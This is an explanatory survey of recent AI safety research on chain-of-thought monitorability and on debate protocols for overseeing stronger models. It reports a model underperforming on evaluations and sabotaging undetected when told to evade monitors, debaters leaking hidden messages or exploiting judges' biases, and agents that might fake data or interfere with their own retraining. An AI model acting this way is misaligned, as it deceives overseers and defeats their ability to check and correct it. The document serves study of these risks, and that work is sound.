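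Keeping graders away from the reasoning may not be enough to preserve it. Rewarding only the outputs can still change how a model reasons, and models trained on the outputs of earlier ones may pick up their habits. Redwood Research suspects that Claude models put less of their thinking into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do. It attributes this mainly to Claude sometimes reasoning in its answers, where training does apply, and less to the accidents. Some developers also shape the reasoning on purpose, as DeepSeek did when it rewarded R1 for reasoning in one language.

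By September 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls preserving monitorability "a core goal". Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being caught. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. It also found Astra better behaved, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. That drop is harder to interpret, though, because Astra's reasoning also reveals less.

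Astra also uses looped Transformers, which pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less concerned about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models reason without writing any of it down. A rule against rewarding written reasoning would not help with such models.

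### Training for informative reasoning

Some kinds of training pressure on reasoning do less damage than others. Developers often reward shorter reasoning to save money, which could remove information a monitor needs. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three ways of doing this. They mostly preserved monitorability. They mostly reduced faithfulness, meaning how well the reasoning explains the answer, but largely because the final answers became less consistent, not because the reasoning lost information. One model could also write longer reasoning than another and still be much harder to monitor.

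*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) challenges the rule against training on reasoning. Its method trains models to write reasoning that lets a monitor predict their behaviour, and concentrates on the least informative examples. It substantially restored monitorability in models where earlier training had damaged it, including some trained under direct pressure from a monitor. It also improved undamaged models on three benchmarks.

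OpenAI warned about using a monitor to penalise bad intentions, which rewards a model for not mentioning them. This method instead rewards reasoning that matches what the model goes on to do, good or bad. It only works where the developer can find out what the model did, so the training signal would be wrong in the cases that matter most, where misbehaviour goes unnoticed.

### Correct steps by the wrong method

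Checking each step of a written solution can fail to reveal a wrong method, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied solutions that reach the right answer but avoid the skill the problem was meant to test, which they call solution hacking. A model may try candidates until one fits, guess a general formula from a few cases, or recall an answer and check only that it is consistent with the question. Each step can be correct, so a process reward model looking for the first error may find none.

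One task was to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested odd numbers near it for primality and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model searched instead of using the number theory they expected. But a number has only one set of prime factors, so a match proves the answer is correct. The solution is poor evidence that the model knows number theory, but it is enough for someone who only wants the factors.

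Shortcuts matter more for oversight when they leave the answer unsupported, as when a model never rules out other candidates. The definition covers both kinds of shortcut. A developer who wants a judge to penalise either has to specify which methods are acceptable for each problem and whether the reasoning as a whole establishes its conclusion.

Ren and colleagues found hacking in 2.2% of solutions to common mathematics problems, 28.3% at olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers credited as correct were hacks. These rates come from an automatic judge, which agreed with experts on about 75% of 300 solutions they had labelled and caught 61% of the hacks they found. The researchers therefore call their rates lower bounds. But the same figures imply that the experts considered about a third of the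 flagged solutions clean, so the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, since the judge flagged 32.4% of the sample and the experts 35.2%.

On a set of hard mathematics problems, telling models not to take shortcuts and letting them decline to answer lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%. The models declined 27.3% of the questions. About 7 of the 13.3 points lost were correct answers reached by a shortcut. The other 6 or so were answers that the judge had accepted as properly derived, which fell from 41.2% to 35.2%.

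## 2025 to 2026: debate protocols for claims that survive small errors

In an obfuscated argument, neither debater can find the false step. Doubly-efficient debate avoids such arguments by making the proposer write out every step. Two protocols from 2025 and 2026 let debaters expand only the disputed part when the claim doesn't depend on any single piece of evidence.

### Stable and fragile arguments

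Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that writes a social science paper and relies on a statistical assumption. Suppose the assumption is justified if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. There are 99 papers, and the proposer says that 66 of them qualify. If the assumption is in fact unjustified, at most 49 do, so the proposer is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic who doesn't know which ones are wrong can pick one at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, slightly more than a quarter, of finding a false claim. With ten picks, the critic finds at least one about 95% of the time.

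If the proposer says that 50 of the 99 papers qualify, one false claim would overturn the conclusion, and the critic has to check all 50 to be sure. Most obfuscated arguments are like this. In the prime number example, the error is a single false claim among 1,000.

A stable argument can therefore have a false conclusion only if many of its sub-claims are false, and then sampling will find one. A protocol that accepts only stable arguments works without anyone knowing where the flaw is, but it also rejects true claims whose only known arguments are fragile, including mathematical proofs, in which every step has to hold. Li and colleagues consider rejecting such claims reasonable when the steps rest on imprecise human judgement.

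Sampling alone is not enough, because the judge may be unable to decide whether a paper is correct. The debaters then have to split the claim that it is correct into further sub-claims, and small errors can grow from one level to the next.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025. The critic, called the estimator, only states how likely each sub-claim is to be true and never has to name a false one. The proposer, called the prover, has to find fault with those estimates.

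1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into $q$ sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A program draws a set of answers from those probabilities and works out whether they make the claim true. This checks the new estimates against the estimator's earlier one.
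5. The prover chooses a sub-claim, which becomes the claim for the next round.
6. After $d$ rounds, a person judges the last sub-claim.

Number the rounds downwards from $d$ to 1, with 0 for the person's verdict. Let $p_k$ be the estimator's probability for the current claim, and let $a_k$ be 1 if the prover calls it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. Let $v_k$ be 1 if the drawn answers, or the person at the end, make the claim true, and 0 otherwise. The prover earns

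$$R_k = \rho^{-k}\, a_k\,(v_k - p_k)$$

and the estimator loses the same amount. The number $\rho$ limits how fragile the argument may be. It also sets the stakes, which grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round. At the start, the prover earns an average of $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ times the probability that the estimator gave to the prover's answer.

The table shows this calculation for a true claim, an honest prover, one round of splitting and $\rho = 4$, which is roughly right for 66 papers out of 99. The estimator's figures are invented.

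| What the estimator does | Initial reward | Consistency check | Person's verdict | Prover's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 100% for the claim and is right about the papers | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Gives 10% for the claim and is right about the papers | 0.006 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.231 |
| Gives 10% for the claim and lowers its estimates for the papers to match | 0.006 | 0 | At least 0.225 | At least 0.231 |

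The estimator gains a little at first by lying, but it then has to contradict either itself or the person, and either contradiction loses it more than it gained.

This works only if the argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if errors of at most $\varepsilon$ in the probabilities of the sub-claims can change the probability of the conclusion by at most $\rho\varepsilon$. The estimator in the last row can support a lie of 90 percentage points about the claim only if it is wrong by at least 22.5 points about some paper, and the prover can pick that paper. With 50 papers out of 99, $\rho$ is 50, and errors of 1.8 points per paper would support the same lie. The prover would gain very little by exposing such small errors.

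Now suppose a dishonest prover uses the obfuscated argument about prime numbers, claiming that a number is prime because none of 1,000 ranges contains a factor. The estimator correctly gives this conclusion a probability of 0%. It doesn't have to find the flaw to support that estimate, because it can reply that exactly one of the 1,000 claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has an estimated 99.9% chance of being true. The prover can't tell whether that is too high or too low for any given range, so its expected reward from challenging the estimate is zero.

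Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review. A reviewer often can't find the bug in a large change but can tell which parts are likely to contain one. The honest programmer has to supply enough tests that the code is probably right even if the reviewer doubts any single test.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem shows that an honest prover with a $\rho$-stable argument, who can answer every sub-claim, earns at least $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ on average, whatever the estimator does. If a prover's answers are right with probability $c$, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward below $c\,\rho^{-(d+1)} + \eta$, where $\eta$ can be arbitrarily small if the estimator is large enough. The prover therefore does best by answering correctly. If stability fails on 1% of questions and the prover can't answer the sub-claims on another 1%, the proof's calculation puts the prover's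 error rate below 5%, provided training gets close enough to equilibrium.

The second part doesn't require stability, so the protocol also defeats false claims that rest on fragile arguments. The stability requirement limits which true claims an honest prover can establish.

The 2025 version of the main theorem contained an error. It defined stability using each sub-claim's conditional probability, the chance that it is true given the answers to earlier ones, and required errors to shrink between the sub-claims and the claim. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) gave an example in which 90% confidence in each sub-claim led to 95% confidence in the claim. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the overall probability of each sub-claim instead. Errors may now grow by a factor of $\rho$ per round. In the example with 66 papers, if the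 errors tend to occur together, 90% confidence in each could mean as little as 61% confidence in the claim.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a dishonest prover may still win on some of them. The estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's. In the proof, the estimator starts with uniform guesses and corrects them whenever a simple test, built from the prover's behaviour, could distinguish its estimates from the truth. Each correction uses the true answers, so nobody can run this procedure in practice. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists and is not too much larger than the prover, but training has to find it. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

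"Not too much larger" holds only for small numbers of sub-claims, because the bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims. This factor is about 33,000 with five sub-claims and about $10^{89}$ with 99 papers.

In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving added that the debaters must be the same model or similar ones, with access to the same rules of thumb, because a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator can't assess. Barnes, who had discovered the problem of obfuscated arguments, praised the theorem but didn't think it should change anyone's view of the problem much. The original aim was to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and this protocol rejects both if they are fragile. Irving agreed, and the post leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments. One suggestion in the paper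 is to require machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use debate for the rest.

### Choosing sub-claims by weight

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that handles the same class of problems without probability estimates. The critic samples sub-claims, as in the example of the 99 papers.

1. The proposer answers the question.
2. The proposer splits the claim into $q$ sub-claims and answers each one. By a rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote, these answers must imply the answer to the claim, or the proposer loses.
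3. The critic calculates how fragile the argument is. If the result is above the limit $\rho$, the proposer loses.
4. Otherwise the critic picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate moves to that sub-claim.
5. After $d$ levels, a person answers the last sub-claim. The proposer wins if its answer was the same.

The measure of fragility is fractional block sensitivity, a quantity that complexity theorists already used. Call a set $B$ of the proposer's answers sensitive if reversing all of them would change the conclusion. Give each answer $i$ a weight $t_i \ge 0$ so that every sensitive set has a total weight of at least 1, and make the sum of all the weights as small as possible:

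$$\text{fbs} = \min \sum_i t_i \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{i\in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every sensitive set } B$$

If 66 of 99 papers are supporting, a sensitive set must include at least 17 of the 66. A weight of 1/17 on each supporting paper is therefore enough, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. For a two-thirds majority, the total approaches 4 as the number of papers grows. With 50 supporting papers, each one is a sensitive set by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the total is 50. When a conclusion requires all $q$ sub-claims to be true, the total is $q$. Fractional block sensitivity equals the smallest $\rho$ for which an argument is $\rho$-stable.

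The critic picks answer $i$ with probability $t_i$ divided by the total weight. Suppose the proposer's answer to the claim is false. Reversing all of the proposer's false answers to the sub-claims would give the true answers and so change the conclusion. The false answers therefore form a sensitive set and have a total weight of at least 1. Since the weights add up to at most $\rho$, the critic picks a false answer with probability at least $1/\rho$. The same reasoning applies at every level, so over $d$ levels

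$$\Pr[\text{proposer loses}] \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho^{d}}$$

A tree with three levels and 99 sub-claims per claim has 970,299 claims at the bottom. With $\rho = 4$, one debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/64, so 293 debates expose it at least 99% of the time. This is far fewer debates than there are claims, but the number needed still rises quickly with depth, since $\rho^d$ is about a million at ten levels.

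Honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for each side whatever the other does. A proposer with a true claim and a sufficiently stable argument always wins by answering honestly, if it can answer every sub-claim. A critic who follows the sampling rule has at least the stated chance of beating any false answer, without studying the proposer's strategy. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. The guarantee also holds for each question, not just on average. The critic needs to know how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, but not whether any of them is true.

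The calculation treats human judgement as fixed and predictable. If people's answers to the final sub-claims differed from the honest proposer's predictions 1% of the time, that proposer would have about a 95% chance of losing at least one of the 293 debates. A developer then couldn't treat one loss as proof of a false claim. A single debate is also a weak training signal, because a false answer can win up to 63 times out of 64.

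### A limit for protocols of this kind

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box, meaning that the only way to learn what a person would say about a question is to ask. They gave the checking side every advantage. The critic is honest, works together with the judge and sees the whole tree of sub-claims. Suppose every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, and the questions at the bottom are all different. If the critic and judge together look up $m$ human answers and want an error rate of at most $\delta$, then

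$$m \ \ge\ (1-2\delta)\,\rho^{d}$$

For the three-level example with a 5% error rate, that is at least 58 answers. The proof uses a set of human answers that the checkers are unlikely to look up but that would reverse the conclusion if they were different. In that case, the checkers would usually get exactly the same evidence and give the same verdict, which would be wrong.

The bound applies to each argument separately, so a cleverer way of choosing sub-claims won't avoid it. A proposer can look for a more stable argument. Otherwise, further progress requires knowing something about how human judgement works, beyond the answers people give. In complexity theory, opening the black box makes much stronger proofs possible, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" behind a person's judgement. They also wonder whether a critic that can solve the same problems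 as the proposer could exploit the proposer's limitations.

*How to Avoid Debate* shows how such knowledge would help, using one model and no opponent. If human answers followed a low-degree polynomial, the verifier would need only one lookup. The model would commit in advance to all its answers, and the verifier would test them at one random point. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so the test would almost certainly reveal a false set of answers. A database can be encoded as such a polynomial, but human judgement has no known structure of this kind.

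The same paper has a second method that keeps the black box and requires the conclusion to be stable, meaning that it survives a small share of errors in the human answers. If it survives errors in 5% of them, the verifier checks 40 randomly chosen answers. The model has to specify the whole computation in advance, whereas the debaters in Li and colleagues' protocol can split up claims as they go.

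### How much a judge has to read

The lower bound is on the effort of finding a flaw, but judging the flaw once it is found can take very little work. In their 2026 paper on the judge's time, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the input and transcript that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly.

They extend this to any debate that an efficient judge could decide by reading it in full. After the debate, one debater writes out the judge's calculation gate by gate, and the other points to an incorrect gate. The judge reads only that gate and its inputs. They prove that the problems a judge can settle by reading $O(\log n)$ bits, for an input of $n$ bits, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a fixed hint for each input length, and it contains everything that efficient debates can decide.

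The judge can't read much less. With $\ell$ lookups, each of which can depend on the previous answers, a judge can reach fewer than $2^\ell$ places in the input. If the answer depends on every bit of an $n$-bit input, the judge needs at least $\log_2 n$ lookups, or 20 for a million bits. Choosing at random what to read lowers this minimum by at most about three lookups. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that about 20 lookups are enough for a million-bit input, however complex the problem, but their upper bound depends on how many gates the judge's calculation takes. If it takes $n^2$ gates, the bound is 43 lookups.

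These debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the faulty gate. The $\rho^d$ overhead arises when the critic can't find it. Counting the bits a judge reads also understates a human judge's work, since understanding one sentence of a debate may require definitions from many others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a judge could read so little in debates between real language models.

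### From winning strategies to learned ones

All these theorems show that good strategies exist, or that they are best at equilibrium. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) asked whether debaters can learn such strategies. In their model, the debaters don't know how the judge decides. They argue about a series of questions and see only the verdict on each. A mistake is a wrong answer from the proposer, and nobody tells the debaters when one occurs.

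For some problems in this model, debaters who try to beat each other can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. A cooperating critic chooses arguments that help both sides learn how the judge decides, which a critic who only wants to win has no reason to do. But the model assumes the cooperating debaters want to find the truth. Developers can't assume this of the models they train, which is why the 2018 proposal made debaters compete.

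Lechner and colleagues also studied judges who make mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct labels, $k$ wrong labels eventually add only about $k$ mistakes. In debate, for any constant $D$ above 1, some problems take $D$ mistakes to learn with a perfect judge but on the order of $Dk$ when $k$ verdicts are wrong. If 1% of verdicts were wrong and $D$ were 20, the debaters' error rate could be around 20%. These are worst cases, and practical problems may be easier.

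Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train prover-estimator debate with real models. The prover and estimator both started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of long stories used in earlier debate experiments. Larger commercial models replaced the human judge, voting over several checks.

Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration, penalising the squared difference between its probability for a sub-claim and the judge's verdict. They updated the prover every fifth iteration with GRPO, rewarding it for finding poor estimates and for splitting claims in ways that led to correct answers. This follows the advice to train the estimator more often, but it trains the estimator directly on verdicts instead of using the reward specified in the theorem.

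Neither model learned much in up to 100 iterations. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its errors fluctuated without a clear trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the original model stayed almost flat, so training had barely changed it. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to train for 120 iterations. Guan and Hou compared the results with the theory's assumptions:

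| What the theory assumes | What happened |
|---|---|
| The estimator gives well-calibrated probabilities | They were often close to 50%, although the estimator could read the story |
| The prover splits claims into stable arguments | Sub-claims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support |
| Each side learns a good response to the other | The prover hardly changed |
| Verdicts on the final sub-claims are reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

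These failures reinforce one another. Sub-claims that have little to do with the story are hard to judge, the estimator learns little from noisy verdicts, and a poor estimator gives the prover no clear errors to look for.

Guan and Hou attribute the result to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way language models learn, and say that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. Their measurements don't establish this, because the prover barely changed and so never had a chance to respond to the incentives, and the limitations they list include small models, shallow debates and a lack of training in how to split claims. The experiment also included no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so it didn't test the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

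They suggest building up to that test in stages. Researchers would start with sub-claims that a program can check, collect coherent ways to split claims, and train the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable. After that, they would train both models together and introduce arguments with hidden flaws.

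## 2025 to 2026: what a safety argument built on debate must assume

A theorem about debate identifies the strategies that win. A company that wants to rely on a system trained by debate also has to show that training found those strategies and that the system will keep using them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), sets out this fuller argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper offers only a sketch of one because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

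### A research agent in a closed datacentre

Their example is a model, somewhat more capable than people, that does AI research inside the company that built it. Staff send it questions that would take a person 5 to 15 days to answer. It works for about 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. They examine the danger of sabotage, in which the model might fake data, run misleading experiments or hide bugs in its code.

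The company trains the agent with prover-estimator debate and then defends four claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest, which here means that it gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the agent is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

### Whether training finds the winning strategy

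Debaters are good at the game if they are close to an equilibrium that holds against every alternative policy, not just against small changes. A proof can show that such debaters exist at a realistic size, and rewards that level off suggest that training has converged, but it is harder to show that training has reached such an equilibrium. As evidence, Buhl and colleagues note that efficient methods can find equilibria in games small enough to write out as a table. They admit this evidence is weak, since debate between language models is not such a game. When Guan and Hou later tried to train small models this way, the prover barely changed.

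The company also needs what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees, evidence that the models are not missing substantially higher rewards by leaving some strategies untried. Nobody knows how to obtain them. On the forum where UK AISI posted a version of the sketch, one reader objected that a worst-case guarantee would require getting a model to reveal anything it knows that people could verify, and that this is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. Buhl and colleagues think the problem is at least well defined, because a developer who trusts the reward only has to ask whether the model could have earned more and doesn't need to define or detect hidden motives. But relying on the reward in this way makes the first claim depend on the second, because extra exploration against a faulty reward may only find more of its faults.

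### From winning to correct answers

The company can't check the agent's answers directly, so the argument for the second claim uses an imaginary procedure, M. M would involve writing out every possible argument and counterargument and having judges rule on every path through them, which is far too much work to carry out. The company has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true.

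Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to the match between debate and M, and the stability theorems address them for claims that survive small errors. When an argument is unstable, the protocol gives no answer, which makes it less useful but not less safe. Buhl and colleagues had no evidence that the answers to real research questions are stable.

M's answers could also be false. A proposer might change a word's meaning from one sub-claim to another, as the dishonest debaters of 2019 did with "the iceberg", and judges who each read a single sub-claim would not notice. Prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination, which catches this trick. The judge during training would be a model that imitates people, so the company has to show that people judge these questions well and that the model imitates them faithfully. Trial debates on questions with known answers could support the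 first point, though people who judge mathematics well may judge research plans badly.

### Continued training and survivable errors

The agent will face new kinds of questions after deployment, and it might have behaved well only because it was in training. The third claim therefore requires the company to keep training the agent while it is in use. Every answer and action goes to a debate, and the company regularly updates the agent using the same reward as before. The evidence needed is mostly practical, such as proof that the updates are frequent enough and reach every copy.

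Continued training corrects the agent only after it has acted. Let $\rho$ be the most that a single decision can cost, $k$ the delay before retraining, $T$ the total number of decisions and $\varepsilon'$ the error rate that remains at equilibrium. Compared with a fully aligned system, the total loss is then at most on the order of

$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T$$

The first term is the damage from mistakes made while learning. It grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average damage per decision falls. The second term covers errors that continue at a steady rate. Both terms contain $\rho$, so the bound is useless if one decision could cause a catastrophe. The argument therefore applies only to what Christiano had called low-stakes settings, in which a few bad decisions can do only a little damage.

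For the fourth claim, the company estimates how many bad actions successful sabotage would take, then argues that the agent is unlikely to take that many before the reset. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors were independent, about one run in ten million would contain ten or more. But an agent that behaved perfectly in nine runs and took ten bad actions in the next would have the same average error rate, so the company also needs evidence that errors don't cluster.

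Buhl and colleagues add a check on the finished paper. A separately trained version of the model debates the paper several times, and the company uses it only if it passes every debate. They also warn that copies of the agent might coordinate across resets. In the forum discussion, one of the researchers agreed that the fourth claim was the weakest, and that the sketch had paid too little attention to the chance that the agent would interfere with its own retraining or persuade staff to relax the restrictions.

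Three of the four researchers later described how the setting could fail without sabotage. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that training removes the mistakes reviewers notice and so leaves the ones they are least likely to catch. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes. If ten reports on a safety method all find it reliable using the same flawed test, they provide little more evidence than one report, and existing debate protocols have no good way to combine such evidence. Resetting the datacentre doesn't help, because the next copy is prone to the same mistakes.

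### Errors that judges share

Random mistakes by judges tend to average out over training, but a systematic error favours the same wrong answer every time. More debates then only give the debaters more chances to learn to exploit the error, and the critic may lose even after correctly explaining the judges' mistake.

Adding judges can make a wrong verdict more likely. If 11 judges each have a 40% chance of being wrong, independently of one another, the majority is wrong about 25% of the time. On a misleading question, where each has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 75% of the time, or about 98% with 101 judges. The cognitive scientist Voudouris applies this to debate in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, arguing that debaters can steer arguments towards a judge's blind spots and that a jury helps only if its members' errors are relatively uncorrelated.

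In a 2026 paper on judge hacking, Voudouris, Witte and Akata concluded that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries may reduce the risk, as reported by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The case for juries is theoretical, and it requires a jury to be reliable on the worst claims that debaters can steer towards, not just on average. Copies of one model make a poor jury because their errors can be almost perfectly correlated, as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found for one model family.

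There is some direct evidence that debaters can exploit human biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon, fallacies or extra length. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, averaged over cases where it was right and cases where it was wrong.

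The other side's speeches stayed the same, so the opponent could not point out the trick. The researchers had also kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six model judges. The result shows that such techniques can influence people, but not how well they would work against an opponent who responds. In training, both debaters could learn the same techniques, and their effects might partly cancel. A shared false belief about the subject wouldn't cancel, because it always helps the same answer.

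### Letting the critic overrule the judge

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposed a rule to protect debates from systematic errors by human judges. It assumes that judges are wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of questions, although nobody knows which ones, and lets the critic overwrite the judges' answers on any questions up to that share. The critic could therefore correct every mistake the judges make, so a proposer who wins whatever the critic overwrites is not relying on those mistakes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win exactly when some argument for its claim survives an $\varepsilon$ share of errors.

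The critic can't write out a list of every question it would overrule. Irving's solution is to save a copy of the critic at the start and ask that copy about each question as it comes up. Testing the copy on randomly drawn questions shows whether it stays within the allowance. But the critic would have to work out much of its strategy in advance, which could be very hard.

The rule also has to specify which questions $\varepsilon$ is a share of. Judges might be wrong on only 2% of the questions people normally ask, while trained debaters steer nearly every debate into that 2%. If $\varepsilon$ is instead a share of the questions that come up in debates, the assumption is about strange questions on which judges may never have been tested.

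Wei Dai, a reader of the post, pointed out the opposite difficulty. Questions about one statistical method are a tiny fraction of all questions, so a critic could overwrite every answer about that method and defeat true claims along with false ones. Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ without knowing the right answers. Irving suggested giving some questions to larger teams with more time and expertise, or raising $\varepsilon$ until the system stopped making progress and then lowering it slightly. Irving admitted that the second option would choose $\varepsilon$ for usefulness rather than safety.

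### Honest debaters with other aims

Debaters can choose which true things to say, even if the judge always reaches the right verdict. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe a dispute over whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the proposer can prove it in several ways, but it picks the evidence that also suggests that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the correct verdict, but the proposer has also influenced what the judge believes about the cause of the damage, which was not the question under debate.

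They model this with the version of doubly-efficient debate in which the proposer states a probability at each step. A proposer with a hidden message can shift every probability up slightly to signal one thing or down slightly to signal another. If the shift $\Delta$ is below $1/(16d)$, where $d$ is the 2023 protocol's constant (at least 150, and larger for more sensitive tasks), an honest critic will almost never object and the proposer's chance of winning hardly changes. Over $T$ steps, the information that the transcript reveals about the hidden message is at least a constant multiple of

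$$h\cdot\min\{1,\ \Delta^2T\}$$

where $h$ is the initial uncertainty about the message, in bits. With $d = 150$, the largest safe shift is about 0.0004, so $\Delta^2T$ reaches 1 only after almost six million steps. The leak in this model is therefore slow. Debaters who argue in ordinary language can choose facts, framing and order, which probably gives them much more room.

Holland and colleagues also let the critic object when the proposer's probabilities lean in one direction over the last $W$ steps. A proposer who keeps up a shift of at least $1/(d\sqrt W)$ then wins no more than once in 150 debates. Detecting a shift ten times smaller takes a window a hundred times longer, and the judge must do the extra checking. The guarantee covers only this way of leaking information. The theorems measure what a transcript reveals, not whether a reader notices it or comes to believe something false.

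### The defenders' reply

Buhl and colleagues had already conceded part of this objection. They noted that a research paper might contain only true claims and still mislead, and that debating the agent's actions while it prepares the paper would reduce this risk but not remove it. They were also working on methods, which they called unexploitable search, to address harmful choices that look innocent individually.

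More broadly, the researchers argue that a safety case doesn't have to rest on debate alone. They agree that the argument is not strong with current techniques, and suggest combining it with independent evidence, such as tests of the model's behaviour and studies of its internal workings. A low-stakes setting could still be valuable if the agent's research helped to make later, more dangerous systems safe. One reader expected superhuman debaters to compete at manipulating the judge. One of the researchers replied that recursive debate makes manipulation harder, because a debater can lose over a single misleading step instead of burying it among many claims, but was unsure whether this would work and wanted to see it tested.

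Wei Dai's deeper worry was that debates would raise unfamiliar philosophical questions, which people reason about slowly and are easily misled on. In reply, UK AISI compared human judgement to Newtonian physics, which is wrong in general but reliable within limits that physicists began to notice before they had a better theory. Similarly, debaters might be able to show that a question lies outside the range where human judgement is reliable, even if no judge could follow the correct answer. The system would then decline to answer. UK AISI conceded that this would limit what people could use AI for, and that the approach would fail if success in a contest between AI systems depended on the answers the system declined to give.

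## 2025 to 2026: when debate helps a judge weaker than the debaters

A safety case built on debate needs judges who reach correct verdicts about work they could not have done themselves. Until 2024, debate had mostly helped judges who could not see the text that the debaters could read, and Kenton and colleagues had found little or no benefit when the judge could see everything. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested this harder case again with much stronger models, which they did not train on the debates.

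### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models. In each pair the stronger model played both debaters and a weaker relative judged. Three pairs worked on 976 programming-contest problems. The other two worked on the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from example grids of coloured squares and applies it to a new grid. A debate went as follows:

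1. The proposer writes an answer.
2. The critic reads it and either agrees or disagrees, with reasons.
3. Both make two rounds of speeches, writing at the same time.
4. The judge, who has the problem and the whole exchange, rules the answer right or wrong.

In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defends the same answer without a critic. The critic in the debate condition may agree with the proposer, so it is less adversarial than the opponent in the 2018 game.

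Between 60% and 74% of the proposers' answers were right, so a judge could look accurate by accepting everything. The researchers therefore scored judges by macro-F1. For each of the two labels, "right" and "wrong", they calculated

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct uses of the label}}{\text{all uses of the label} + \text{answers that deserve it}}$$

and then averaged the two results. The table shows three invented judges ruling on 100 answers, of which 60 are right.

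| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60% | 0.375 |
| Tosses a coin | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50% | 0.495 |
| Checks, with some mistakes | 50 of 60 | 25 of 40 | 75% | 0.733 |

Debate clearly helped three pairs. It made no measurable difference to the other two, but the experiment would probably have missed a gain of less than 3 to 5 points (hundredths of macro-F1) in those pairs. The last column gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which the judge had done some of its own checking.

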